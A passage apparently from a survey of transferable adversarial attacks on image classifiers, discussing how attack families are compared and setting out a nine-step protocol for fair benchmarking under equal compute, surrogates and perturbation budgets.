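A test by Zhao and colleagues gives this advice some support. They added DI or MI to attacks from another family, and the order within each family stayed largely the same. There is therefore some reason to expect that the input change that works best alone will still be best after adding momentum. However, the test covered only two additions and doesn't show whether the order holds when newer attacks are combined.

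But a comparison within a family isn't necessarily fair. Wang's classification puts both MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM among the gradient attacks, though MI-FGSM computes 10 gradients and VMI-FGSM at least 200. It also puts VMI-FGSM in a different family from input attacks that need about as much computation. Wang and colleagues themselves compare across families when they observe that input attacks often outperform gradient attacks.

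An attacker with a fixed amount of computing time also has to choose between more input copies, more surrogates and more sampled neighbours. Comparing these options is useful if each is given the same networks, data and number of gradients. OPS, MEF and SGM need only a downloaded network, so they could share one ranking. DRA and LTP also need training images and time to train, so they belong in a separate ranking. Comparing the two groups' results would then show how much the extra data and training help.

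### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. State what the attacker has, including surrogates, training images and computing time, and rank only attacks that need no more than this.
2. Name the exact pretrained weights. Use at least one CNN and one transformer as surrogates, and leave each surrogate out of its own averages.
3. Choose the layer, number of copies and other settings on stand-in networks, then test the attack once on different victims.
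4. Print every victim's error rate on unaltered photographs, and count as successes only photographs that it labelled correctly before the attack.
5. Plot success against the number of gradients per image, for example up to 10, 100 and 1,000. Let each attack divide its allowance as it likes, and report training costs and running times separately.
6. Test both the core technique and the complete published attack, and include the strongest older attacks of the same kind.
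7. Save the images as PNG files, reload them, and check that they are within the budget before showing them to the victim.
8. Repeat attacks that make random choices, retrain generators from new random starting weights, and give an interval for the difference between two attacks on the same photographs.
9. Report CNNs, transformers and each defence separately. Test several budgets and compare attacks at equal values of at least two visibility measures.
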